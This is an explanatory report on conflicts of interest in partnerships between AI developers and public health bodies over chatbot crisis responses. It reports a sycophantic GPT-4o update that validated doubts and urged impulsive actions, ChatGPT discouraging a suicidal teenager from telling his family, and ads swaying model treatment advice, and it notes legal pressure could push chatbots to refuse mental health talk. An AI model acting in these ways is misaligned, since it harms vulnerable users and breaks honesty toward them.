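# Conflicts of interest in partnerships between AI developers and public health bodies

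## What a conflict of interest is, and how AI developers and health bodies work together

AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or the models behind them, now work with public health bodies on how those chatbots answer people who are in crisis or asking about their health. A health body is a public agency, international organisation or publicly mandated service responsible for a population's health, such as a ministry, the World Health Organization (WHO) or a national crisis line. The developer usually contributes money, software or data, while the health body contributes expertise and a name the public trusts. Both may sincerely want safer chatbots, but the developer also has a product to sell, and the health body may one day need to warn people against that product or ask for a law restricting it. If the health body relies on the developer's help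 by then, it may hesitate. Medicine calls this problem a conflict of interest and has dealt with it for decades, mostly in its relations with makers of drugs and devices.

### The definition

A widely used definition comes from *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), a report by an expert committee at the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies. Its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or actions regarding a primary interest. The primary interest is the purpose a person or body is there to serve, which for a health body is the health of the public. A secondary interest is any other gain that could sway judgment about it, such as funding, sales,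 career or reputation.

Most secondary interests are respectable. A helpline manager who wants the helpline to survive another year has a secondary interest, and there is nothing wrong with that. It becomes a problem when it outweighs the primary interest in a decision. Conflict-of-interest rules focus on money because it is easier to count and regulate than ambition or friendship, and the committee did not think money was necessarily more corrupting. The committee also cited research suggesting that small gifts may influence decisions, sometimes without the recipient noticing.

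A conflict of interest is therefore a risk, and it exists whether or not the secondary interest ever changes a decision. Saying that an official has one describes their situation without accusing them of wrongdoing. People still take offence, and some institutions have switched to milder phrases such as "relationships with industry". The National Academies committee believes these phrases hide how serious the risk can be.

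The committee gave two reasons for examining officials' funding, even though an official might reasonably ask to be judged on decisions instead. First, outsiders can rarely establish what motivated a decision, and a serious attempt to find out would be slow and intrusive. Second, patients and the public usually can't judge whether the decision was right, and the experts who could may be able to do so only after the damage has occurred.

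The International Organization for Standardization's *Conflict of interest in organizations* (2025) distinguishes actual, apparent and potential conflicts. The 2009 committee had argued against contrasting "actual" with "perceived" conflicts, because the contrast suggests that no conflict exists until someone has favoured the secondary interest. The older view seems safer for chatbot replies about suicide, since a bad reply can do harm long before anyone reviews how it came to be written.

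Some hard choices involve no conflict of interest. If a user tells a chatbot about a plan to die and begs it to tell no one, protecting the user's privacy conflicts with protecting their safety. Both duties have a claim to come first, and the committee calls this kind of dilemma a conflict of obligation. It becomes a conflict of interest only when something like the fear of losing customers or a grant is a factor in the decision.

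### Conflicts that belong to an organisation

An adviser who owns shares in an AI developer has an individual conflict. An organisation has an institutional conflict when its own financial interests, or those of its senior officials, create the risk. The Institute of Medicine names gifts and grants from companies among the sources of institutional conflict, and gives the example of a grant to a professional society to write a clinical guideline.

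Institutional conflicts are harder to police than individual ones. When a researcher has a stake in a company, someone more senior who doesn't share it can usually review the case. When the institution itself stands to gain, its leaders' reputations and tenure often depend on its finances, so the committee wanted the governing board to take charge. The US Public Health Service's 1995 rules had deliberately left institutional conflicts out, and in a survey by the Association of American Medical Colleges, only 38 percent of responding institutions had a policy covering their own financial interests. *Public health journals' requirements for authors to disclose funding* (Daou, Hakoum and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar gap among 163 journals with a disclosure policy. Of these, 89 percent asked about the author's own financial ties, while a quarter asked about those of the author's institution.

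Procedures for handling individuals' conflicts of interest are now routine. When a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, an official delivered a conflict of interest statement before the opening remarks, according to the FDA's summary. Such a statement covers the people taking part in the meeting and would not ordinarily reveal that an organisation's budget depends on a company.

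An institutional conflict can grow into capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with. This can happen without bribery, through dependence, pressure, or assumptions that officials pick up from the company's staff over years of joint work. For example, officials may come to assume that the task is always to improve a chatbot's replies, and never to ask whether some users should be talking to it at all. Dependence is the easiest of the three to measure. For its 2006–2007 budget, the American Academy of Family Physicians, a professional society rather than a public agency, expected about 42 percent of its $80 million income to come from the pharmaceutical industry. It estimated that refusing all industry money would have meant raising members' dues by about $600, to roughly $1,000 a year. These figures indicate how much the academy depended on industry money, but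 they are not evidence that it changed its advice to suit the industry.

Legitimacy is also at stake. A body's decisions are legitimate when the public has good reason to accept them because of who took part, how the body decided and what resulted. The National Academies committee gave conflict of interest policy two purposes, sound judgment and public confidence, and warned that people may not accept even valid decisions where secondary interests are prominent. For example, a crisis line could give an AI developer good advice and still lose callers' trust when they learn who paid for it.

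### Why chatbots became a public health matter

Chatbots became a public health issue because so many people use them. A 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) found that around half of American adults and 64 percent of teenagers use chatbots. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, reports that 24 percent of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults said they had used language models for mental health. Much of this use is on general-purpose products that were not designed as mental health services.

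The most quoted figures on users in crisis come from a developer. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's chief executive had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million earlier that month, as Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* noted. On that total, the percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

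Both numbers are based on what conversations appear to indicate, not on clinical diagnoses. Windows Central described the 560,000 as users turning to the chatbot for mental health help, but that is a different group, since someone in a manic episode may be asking for help with a business plan. The suicide estimate for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while OpenAI's separate estimate for messages, 0.05 percent, also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. In addition, 0.15 percent of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but the categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

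Because these crises are rare, even a small error rate can also distort the estimates. If 700 users in a million are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, it will flag about 1,000 people who are not in crisis, more than the number who are. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to find enough of the true cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially. But its announcement gives no error rate for its detection, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figures are too high or too low, or by how much. Nearly a year later, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the same release for its own estimate that more than a million users discuss suicide and self-harm each week. A suicide prevention agency that wants newer or more detailed numbers has to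 ask the company for them, which is one reason data can give a company bargaining power.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research finding that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail at crisis referral (directing the user to a helpline, an emergency service or a trusted person).

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* on 20 November 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot to support mental health, including those built for therapy. GAO also reported that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Two companies have advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review but does not guarantee authorisation. The lack of authorisation does not prove that a product is dangerous,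 but it means that no US regulator has tested the developers' claims before millions of people rely on the replies. Standards for crisis response therefore depend heavily on what developers and health bodies work out between them.

### What each side gives and gets

A health body can shape a chatbot in several ways, and the terms of exchange vary considerably. The table shows what the health body and the developer give each other in each case.

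| Way of shaping a chatbot | The health body gives | The AI developer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | A standard that any developer can use and any critic can read | Usually nothing |
| Private advice | Staff time, clinical judgment, often the use of its name | Money, in-kind support, data, influence over the product |
| Referral lists | Checked helpline details, and people to answer the calls | A route to the helpline for users in crisis, sometimes a grant |
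| Procurement | Payment and a specification | Software or a service on contract terms |
| Legal duties | Expertise to lawmakers, sometimes enforcement | Compliance, under threat of penalty |

In-kind support is help given as software, staff time, advertising space or data instead of money. Donated licences are an example, whereas helpline grants are cash support.

One example of published guidance comes from a WHO-backed workshop on 29 January 2026, when more than 30 experts met online under the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, a Dutch university centre that formally collaborates with WHO. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) reported their three recommendations in March. The first is that governments, health systems and industry should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, whether or not a product is intended for mental health. The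 second is that assessments of AI systems should track effects on mental health, including long-term ones such as emotional dependence. The third is that mental health experts and people with lived experience, including young people, should help design any tool used for support. One participant called for "independent investments" to test the effects, though WHO's AI lead wanted both public and private resources.

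These conclusions do not have the standing of a formal WHO guideline, though the headline of a trade report, HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health*, credited them to WHO itself. Developers can now follow the recommendations, and journalists can check whether a developer has done so.

Private advice leaves much less for outsiders to check. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians from a network it had built. They wrote ideal replies, rated the model's answers and commented on the company's approach. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time when judging whether a reply was desirable. Good clinicians differ, so if a grant swayed an adviser towards the reply that suited the company, the result would look like ordinary professional judgment. The National Academies committee observed that many medical decisions are close calls, with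 plausible reasons on several sides, and that whether people accept them may then depend on whether they can trust the person deciding.

AI developers fund tests as well as advice. Vota (2026) reported in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, will award $5 million for benchmarks that assess whether a model answers a distressed user safely.

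Referral lists are a more modest form of partnership, and often clearly useful. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a partnership with ThroughLine, a helpline directory provider, to show users local crisis lines. Even this arrangement adds work for the helplines, which have to answer the extra calls.

In a public-private partnership, a public body and a company pursue a stated common goal and share work or resources. Buying a service is different, because the public body pays and can specify what it wants. In May 2026, for example, a US federal agency awarded $255 million to Vibrant Emotional Health to run the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres, according to HHS's *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million to Administer 988 Lifeline* (2026). In a partnership with an AI developer, the company may instead support the public body, often without charge,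 and it is harder to say what the company expects in return.

Regulation differs again because the company has to comply. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services counted around 100 chatbot bills introduced in US states in 2026, of which 16 became law. California had already passed a law requiring some chatbot operators to report to its suicide prevention office. Regulators may also be able to act under existing law. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, includes the argument that health chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Health are already medical devices in law and that the FDA should treat them so. One government can easily have several of these relationships with a developer at once, buying its software and taking its advice on a helpline while drafting the rules the company must obey. Each arrangement might be harmless alone, but together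 they give officials reasons to be lenient with a company that is also their supplier and partner.

### An invented case

In an invented case, a national suicide prevention office writes its country's guidance on suicide and oversees the national helpline. An AI developer whose chatbot is popular in the country asks the office to advise on which signs should trigger a crisis referral, how early in a conversation the referral should come, and how it should be worded. The developer offers free software licences for the office's staff, a grant for the helpline, and summary data on how many users in the country show signs of suicidal thinking. The data would not include individual conversations. The developer does not ask for the office's endorsement or silence.

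Every part of the offer could serve the public. The grant would pay for people to answer calls, and the office might see a rise in distress in the data before it appears in official statistics. The office's primary interest is to prevent suicides, and advising on a product that so many people use is a sensible way to do that. But the office would also acquire secondary interests in keeping the helpline funded, the software free and the data coming. Suppose that after a year its clinicians decide that the chatbot should end certain long conversations much sooner, and the developer disagrees. Even if the clinicians have no personal stake in the company, the director who has to decide whether to take the dispute public also has to find the helpline's budget for the following year.

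## Whether partnerships with industry have improved health

A health body might reasonably accept some risk to its judgment if a partnership made people healthier, but few researchers have checked whether partnerships do. Parker, Zaragoza and Hernández-Aguado (2019), in *Promoting population health with public-private partnerships*, searched two large databases of research papers in June 2018 and found 36 studies covering 25 partnerships. All of them concerned health promotion, meaning work that helps people live more healthily, such as campaigns on diet or exercise. The researchers excluded partnerships that only supplied care, medicines or vaccines. They also excluded partnerships with the tobacco industry, because they thought it widely accepted that tobacco companies have no legitimate role in health promotion.

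### What the evaluations found

Parker and colleagues sorted the partnerships by how much each company's business competed with the partnership's activity. Fruit and vegetable growers had no conflict with a campaign for healthy weight, while makers of alcohol, fast food or sugary drinks had a high potential for conflict. Meat and dairy producers and supermarkets fell in between, as did groups of companies that the original papers described too vaguely to judge.

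An evaluation counted as independent only if every author's employer and every funder was unrelated to the partners. Officials who had worked on a partnership did not qualify as independent, nor did academics whom the company had paid, because anyone who has put time into a partnership has a reason to want it to look good.

The reviewers then graded each evaluation's conclusion on a four-step scale from critical to supportive. Sixteen of the 25 were on the supportive side. The table shows how many in each group were critical or semi-critical. Its last column leaves out seven partnerships against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which affect the comparison a good deal.

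| Group | Critical, all 25 partnerships | Critical, without the 7 on infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| High potential for conflict | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Moderate potential | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Low potential | 1 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Independent evaluation | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Non-independent evaluation | 0 of 14 | 0 of 7 |
| Independence unclear | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Across the full set, evaluators criticised most of the partnerships with a high potential for conflict and hardly any of those with a low potential, and no evaluator with a tie to a partnership criticised it. The seven infectious disease partnerships strengthen both patterns, because all seven received favourable evaluations, none of those evaluations was independent, and none of the companies had a business that competed with the health aim. But the evaluations might have been favourable only because handing out mosquito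 nets is easier than changing what people eat.

Without them, the result on independence still holds. Eight of ten verdicts were critical, against none of seven, a difference that would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand tries. The result on conflict of interest becomes much less certain, because with so few partnerships left, the difference between seven out of ten and one out of four could easily be due to chance.

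Even the result on independence has more than one explanation. People with a stake in a partnership may judge it too favourably. Independent researchers may also prefer to study partnerships that are already controversial, where even a fair evaluation would find more to criticise. Findings also differed by quality. Seven of the nine evaluations that Parker and colleagues rated as strong were critical, but none of the seven they rated as weak was. Careful work may expose failures that careless work misses, but the reviewers devised the quality scale themselves and acknowledged that it had not been validated.

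In addition, up to four of the 25 partnerships may belong to a single government policy, the UK's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which was a set of voluntary agreements between government and industry. Nine of the 36 papers dealt with the Deal, and the reviewers treated its strands on food, alcohol, physical activity and work as separate partnerships.

Some of the favourable papers had clear financial ties to industry. The foundation of the confectionery company Mondelēz fully funded one paper on partnerships against childhood obesity and directly paid one of its senior authors.

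The biggest weakness is in what the evaluators measured. Only two of the 25 evaluations reported any health outcome in numbers. Both were favourable, and neither was of high quality. Another 11 measured an intermediate step towards better health, and 12 only described how the partnership had worked. These 23 evaluations therefore do not show whether the partnerships improved or harmed anyone's health, whether the verdict recorded in the review was supportive or critical.

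Parker and colleagues nonetheless recommended that health bodies avoid agreements with companies whose business has a high potential to compete with the activity, and they supported ending all interaction with the food and drinks industry on preventing non-communicable diseases such as diabetes. These positions go further than their data on outcomes, but they defended them as a precaution because such partnerships can delay laws and lend companies credibility with no proven gain. They also cited two opponents, Iliff and Jha, who argued that accepting only companies with harmless products would rule out nearly every possible partner. Both sides are arguing about what to do when evidence is missing, and they disagree largely about who should have to provide it.

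A later commentary, *Public-Private Partnerships With Unhealthy Commodity Industries*, still found no clear evidence that partnerships work in health promotion. It relied partly on the same review, so it adds little independent support.

### Partners that profit from the health aim

The case for working with companies is strongest where the company sells what people need. Three of the 36 papers evaluated Tanzania's national voucher scheme for distributing mosquito nets, or its predecessor. A company that makes nets earns more when more families sleep under them, which is also what the health ministry wants. The same holds for an effective vaccine or malaria drug. Employers can have a similar interest, since treating HIV or tuberculosis keeps their staff at work. By contrast, a brewer that helps to run a campaign against heavy drinking loses sales if the campaign succeeds.

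The net maker and the ministry share an interest in the programme's success, but the net maker would still like a higher price and would rather the ministry didn't hear about a competitor's better net. These are ordinary problems of buying and selling, and a ministry can deal with many of them through competitive tenders and its own product tests.

The evidence that partnerships with industry have improved health is weaker than the argument that they should. The infectious disease evaluations in the review were unanimous, but they all came from people with ties to the partnerships. On drugs and vaccines for diseases of the poor, Parker and colleagues said only that some countries may have seen success and that the academic literature was limited. When a company's sales align with a health goal, there is good reason to expect a partnership to work, but a health body would still need to measure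 whether it did.

An AI developer could resemble the net maker or the brewer, depending on what the health body asks of it. Adding a correct helpline number to a reply costs the developer almost nothing, but meeting other requests may drive users away.

### Vaccine advertising on Facebook and Instagram

Technology companies joined the response to COVID-19 on a huge scale, and researchers measured some of the results far better than the evaluators in Parker's review had. Facebook, now Meta, was among the most active companies. In *Reaching Billions of People With COVID-19 Vaccine Information* (Jin, 2021), it said it would give health ministries, charities and UN agencies $120 million in advertising credits, and offered them training and marketing support.

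*Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) analysed 819 randomised experiments on vaccine advertisements that 174 public health organisations ran on Facebook and Instagram between December 2020 and November 2021. The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. It is unclear how much of that sum came from Facebook's credits.

In each experiment, Meta's system randomly assigned users to see or not see an advertisement just before it was due to appear. Some users from both groups later received a survey question, such as how safe they thought a COVID-19 vaccine was for people like them, or whether they knew where to get one locally. The advertisement's effect was the difference between the two groups in the share of favourable answers.

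Single experiments were nearly useless for judging whether a campaign worked. The average experiment had about 1,900 responses and could reliably detect only changes of about six percentage points or more, roughly ten times the true average effect. Of the 819 experiments, 99 passed a loose test of statistical significance, but about 82 would have passed by chance alone. A health ministry that relied on its own result could easily have expanded a campaign that did nothing or dropped one that worked.

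When Athey and colleagues pooled all the experiments, a small effect became clear. Advertisements raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7 percent. The largest gain, 1.23 points, was in knowing where to get vaccinated. They detected no effect on the question closest to actual behaviour, which was how likely people were to get a vaccine. However, only 40 experiments included that question, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the average.

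Athey and colleagues estimated that the campaigns' small effects, spread over 2.1 billion people, had shifted about 11.6 million people to a favourable answer, at a cost of $3.41 each. They also estimated that each additional vaccination cost $5.68. This second figure is much less secure because it rests on a comparison of US counties, in which each additional favourable answer was associated with about 0.6 additional vaccinations. An advertisement that changes someone's survey answer won't necessarily lead them to get vaccinated, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't check whether it did because they had no data on who was vaccinated.

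Smaller studies had similar results. In Nigeria, *Randomised experimental evaluation of a social media campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccination* reports that a campaign strengthened social norms in favour of vaccination and reduced hesitancy, but the rise in vaccination was not statistically significant. *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico*, an analysis of five campaigns that used Meta's own testing tool, reports large gains in recall of the advertisements, modest gains in beliefs, and no change in concern about side effects.

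Meta supplied the data for the 819-experiment study and had run the experiments with the health organisations. One of the four researchers was a Meta employee who owned shares in the company, another was a contractor whose work Meta paid for, and Athey had received research funding from Meta and had previously been a consultant for it. Under Parker's rule the study would count as non-independent. Its design still protects it against some forms of bias, because the researchers included nearly every relevant experiment on the platform and so could not have picked only the flattering ones.

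The experiments compared people who saw a vaccine advertisement on Facebook with people who used Facebook and didn't see it, so they could not measure how the rest of Facebook affected confidence in vaccines. According to Jin, by February 2021 the company had removed more than 12 million pieces of content containing COVID-19 misinformation that could lead to imminent physical harm. Nobody knows how many people had read them first. A partnership can do measurable good through one part of a product while the product's overall effect on health remains unknown. The same could happen with a chatbot if a health body tested only whether its advice had improved the chatbot's replies to people in crisis.

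### A trial that counted infections

*Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021) measured movement and illness rather than opinions. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas 2020, doctors and nurses on the research team used their phones to record 20-second videos urging people to stay at home. The team ran the videos as Facebook advertisements in 13 US states, reaching about 12 million users at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas.

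The team randomised in two stages because Facebook published figures on its users' movements by county, while state health departments published infections by postcode area. It first assigned 820 counties at random to high or low intensity, then randomly chose three-quarters of the postcode areas in each high-intensity county and one-quarter in each low-intensity county to get the videos. The researchers compared high- and low-intensity counties to see whether people travelled less, and compared infections directly between postcode areas with and without the videos.

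In the three days before each holiday, people in high-intensity counties cut the distance they travelled by about one percentage point more than people in low-intensity counties. In the two weeks beginning five days after the holiday, recorded infections were 3.5 percent lower in the areas that got the videos (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2 percent). Infections are a health outcome, which 23 of the 25 evaluations in Parker's review lacked.

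It isn't obvious how the trial's videos reduced infections, because people were just as likely to leave home on the holiday itself. Breza and colleagues suggested that seeing neighbours might carry less risk than visiting family far away. The fall in infections was not statistically significant for Thanksgiving alone, and the benefit seems to have faded after the first two weeks. Before Christmas, the team dropped 60 rural, strongly Republican counties for fear of a backlash, so it is harder to know how people there would have responded to the videos.

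In an earlier version of the paper, *Doctors’ and Nurses’ Social Media Ads Reduced Holiday Travel and COVID-19 infections* (2021), the researchers disclosed that Facebook had given them the advertising credits and introduced them to the marketing firm that placed the videos. Facebook also checked the videos against its usual advertising policies, but had no other part in designing, running or interpreting the trial. The researchers had registered their main outcomes in advance, and the infection counts came from state governments. Facebook could therefore help the campaign reach people, but had little influence over whether it appeared to succeed.

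### The NHS COVID-19 app

The largest estimated benefit comes from a contact tracing app that the National Health Service (NHS) launched in England and Wales in September 2020. Phones running the app exchanged random codes by Bluetooth when they were close together. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app sent a notification to quarantine to people who had recently been nearby. The app ran on a system that Apple and Google had built into their phones.

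About 16.5 million people, 28 percent of the population, used the NHS COVID-19 app regularly in its first months. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated in two ways how many cases the app had prevented by the end of December 2020. One estimate came from a model that multiplied the number of notifications by the chance that a notified person was infected (about 6 percent), the share of onward infections that a prompt quarantine could still stop, how well people kept to quarantine, and the number of later cases each infection would have led to. This gave 284,000 cases averted (range 108,000 to 450,000). Adherence to quarantine was the least certain of these inputs. In one UK survey only 11 percent of people in quarantine reported following the rules properly, while more recent surveys put adherence above 80 percent, so the researchers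 used a value in between.

Their other method compared neighbouring local authorities with different rates of app use, and estimated that the app averted 594,000 cases in a period when about 1.9 million occurred. Comparisons like this can mislead, because the app was more popular in rural and better-off places. The researchers found that app use was linked to case numbers from before the app existed, which the app cannot have caused. That link disappeared when they compared only neighbours with similar earlier case numbers. Some bias may remain, because app use was not randomly assigned.

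A change to the app's settings in late October 2020 happened to provide evidence that the app prevented infections. The change nearly tripled the number of notifications per infected user, and the estimated benefit rose by a similar factor, as Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*. Using an updated model, they estimated that the app averted about one million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Results elsewhere could be far smaller. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* gives an upper figure of 10,894 infections averted between March and July 2021 in the six provinces where people used that country's app most.

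In the first NHS study, the ties were mainly to the public partner. The UK health department ran the app, controlled the data and paid for part of the research, and most of the researchers had worked on the app or advised the department. Applied strictly, Parker's rule would exclude this study and the two on Facebook advertising, which are three of the more informative studies of partnerships between health bodies and technology companies. A tie to a partner is a reason to examine more closely how a study was done, and the Facebook video trial is the most credible because its infection counts came from outside the partnership.

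### Apple and Google's terms

Health agencies that wanted to use Apple and Google's system had to accept the companies' technical conditions. The main dispute was over who would hold the record of contacts. In a centralised design, phones send their records to a database run by a health authority, which works out whom to warn. In a decentralised design, the records stay on the phones, and each phone checks whether it has been near an infected user's phone. Privacy experts generally favoured decentralised apps because no government would have a list of who had met whom. Some public health experts wanted centralised apps, which would have let them spot clusters of infection and hold back unnecessary warnings, such as those to people separated from an infected user by a wall, which blocks the virus but not Bluetooth signals.

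Apple and Google supported only the decentralised design. Sharon (2020), in *Blind-sided by privacy?*, collected accounts of what happened when governments objected. French officials, who were already building a centralised app, asked for a workaround, but the companies refused. France carried on without their system, and the press portrayed it as less careful about privacy than the two firms. A Latvian representative, whose government did adopt the system, described running into "a Silicon Valley-built brick wall". Officials in the UK and North Dakota expressed similar frustration. Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2025), in *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine*, noted that Germany, Norway and the UK all had to redesign centralised apps they had already developed.

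Google and Apple set other conditions. According to *Contact tracing apps*, they supported one app per country, gave access only to health authorities and ruled out any use for advertising. *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps* describes how they also controlled which apps could use the system and how long it would keep running in a given region. Both companies and the UK's data protection regulator approved the design of the NHS app, including what data it collected.

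A careful health ministry might have set most of these conditions itself. The design closely resembled one that European academics had proposed, and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed it. Kraaijeveld and Sharon accept that the outcome was good for privacy, but they object that two companies settled a question of public health policy that elected governments were still debating, and that no health agency could overrule them. The privacy protections also prevented the NHS from linking successive reports from the same phone, so Wymant and colleagues couldn't see which notified users later tested positive and had to estimate the number.

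The companies' leverage came from their control of the phones rather than from a grant or gift, so a rule covering only payments would not have applied to it. A developer has much the same leverage over a health body that advises on its chatbot's crisis replies. The health body can recommend when a referral should appear and how to word it, but the developer decides what the chatbot does and how much data outsiders may see.

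## Where an AI developer's business pulls against safe crisis responses

A health body has to judge an AI developer's conflict of interest separately for each product decision. The developer loses little by sending a user to a crisis line, since someone who gets help may well come back. Persuading a lonely user to close the app after three hours conflicts more with the developer's business because it reduces use of the product. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, and other developers may behave differently.

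### Agreeable answers

Developers train chatbots partly on what users like. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's answers on qualities such as accuracy, safety and appeal to users, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People tend to like being agreed with, so if their approval counts for too much, the model becomes sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing too readily. This is a nuisance for most users, but if someone believes that their family would be better off without them, an agreeable reply can confirm the belief.

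In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It had done well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first had liked it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and followed the users' judgement. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release, and later said the launch was "the wrong call".

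Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four of them said that users in the trial were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose. By then the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it.

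Flattery also hurt OpenAI, since vocal users complained at once and the company was embarrassed. But going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding, so OpenAI restored one from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Users' complaints are less likely to correct flattery that people enjoy than flattery that annoys them.

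### Long sessions and emotional attachment

A user who returns often is more likely to pay for a subscription or see advertisements, and growing use helps a company raise money from investors. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. According to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. This is some of the clearest public evidence of an engagement target, and it dates from the same month that OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis.

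OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and argues that people return because ChatGPT is useful. It also writes in *Ads in ChatGPT*, "We don't optimize for time spent." That is compatible with a target for daily users, because someone can return every day for five minutes. But the target gives the company a reason to resist advice that would persuade a dependent user to stay away for a week.

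It is harder to establish that long use causes harm. In March 2025, Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* described two studies by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One surveyed 4,076 people and analysed more than 4 million of their conversations, and the other recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, but lonely people may also have used the chatbot more.

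A strong argument for limiting some ChatGPT sessions is that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged after the parents of Adam Raine sued. Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT, which had sometimes suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family. ChatGPT now encourages users to take breaks, which reduces use less than a fixed limit would.

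Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states treat the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. The complaints share lawyers and long passages of text, so they should count as one set of allegations rather than eight.

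### Advertising and subscriptions

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, linked the change to internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. Advertisers bid in an auction and pay by views or clicks, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), so more conversation creates more opportunities to earn revenue.

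OpenAI says it keeps advertisements away from conversations about personal or mental health. If this works, the company has no direct advertising incentive to prolong a crisis conversation. The conflict arises in borderline cases, such as when someone asking about sleeping pills may be shopping or may be in danger. OpenAI gives up possible advertising income whenever it classes such a conversation as sensitive.

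OpenAI promised at launch, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), to keep advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April the company stopped blocking them by default where users seek medical advice, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported, though personal and mental health conversations remained off limits. SE Ranking, which sells advertisement tracking, found advertisements on 28.69 percent of the commercial healthcare prompts it tested in July. Because these prompts were not personal health conversations, the figure does not show that OpenAI broke its rules.

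OpenAI also says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that the model can't see an advertisement unless the user shares it. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases, in which a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35 to 47.6 percent. The result gives a health body good reason to check that ChatGPT's answers are kept separate from advertisements, though it doesn't show that those answers are biased.

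A developer that charges a flat monthly fee gains from keeping subscribers, but not necessarily from longer conversations. The fee is the same however long a user talks, and the developer pays for the computing power used in every reply. Anthropic says that Claude will remain free of advertisements, which removes one conflict, but the company could still benefit if users became attached enough to keep paying.

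### Legal exposure

The threat of lawsuits gives developers a strong reason to prevent deaths, but it can also push them towards replies that are easy to defend in court and of little use to the user. Families have sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT said to people who later died. The company also faces a claim that it broke California law by advising a man on treatment for mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. A developer worried about both kinds of claim could have its chatbot refuse to discuss mental health and show a hotline number.

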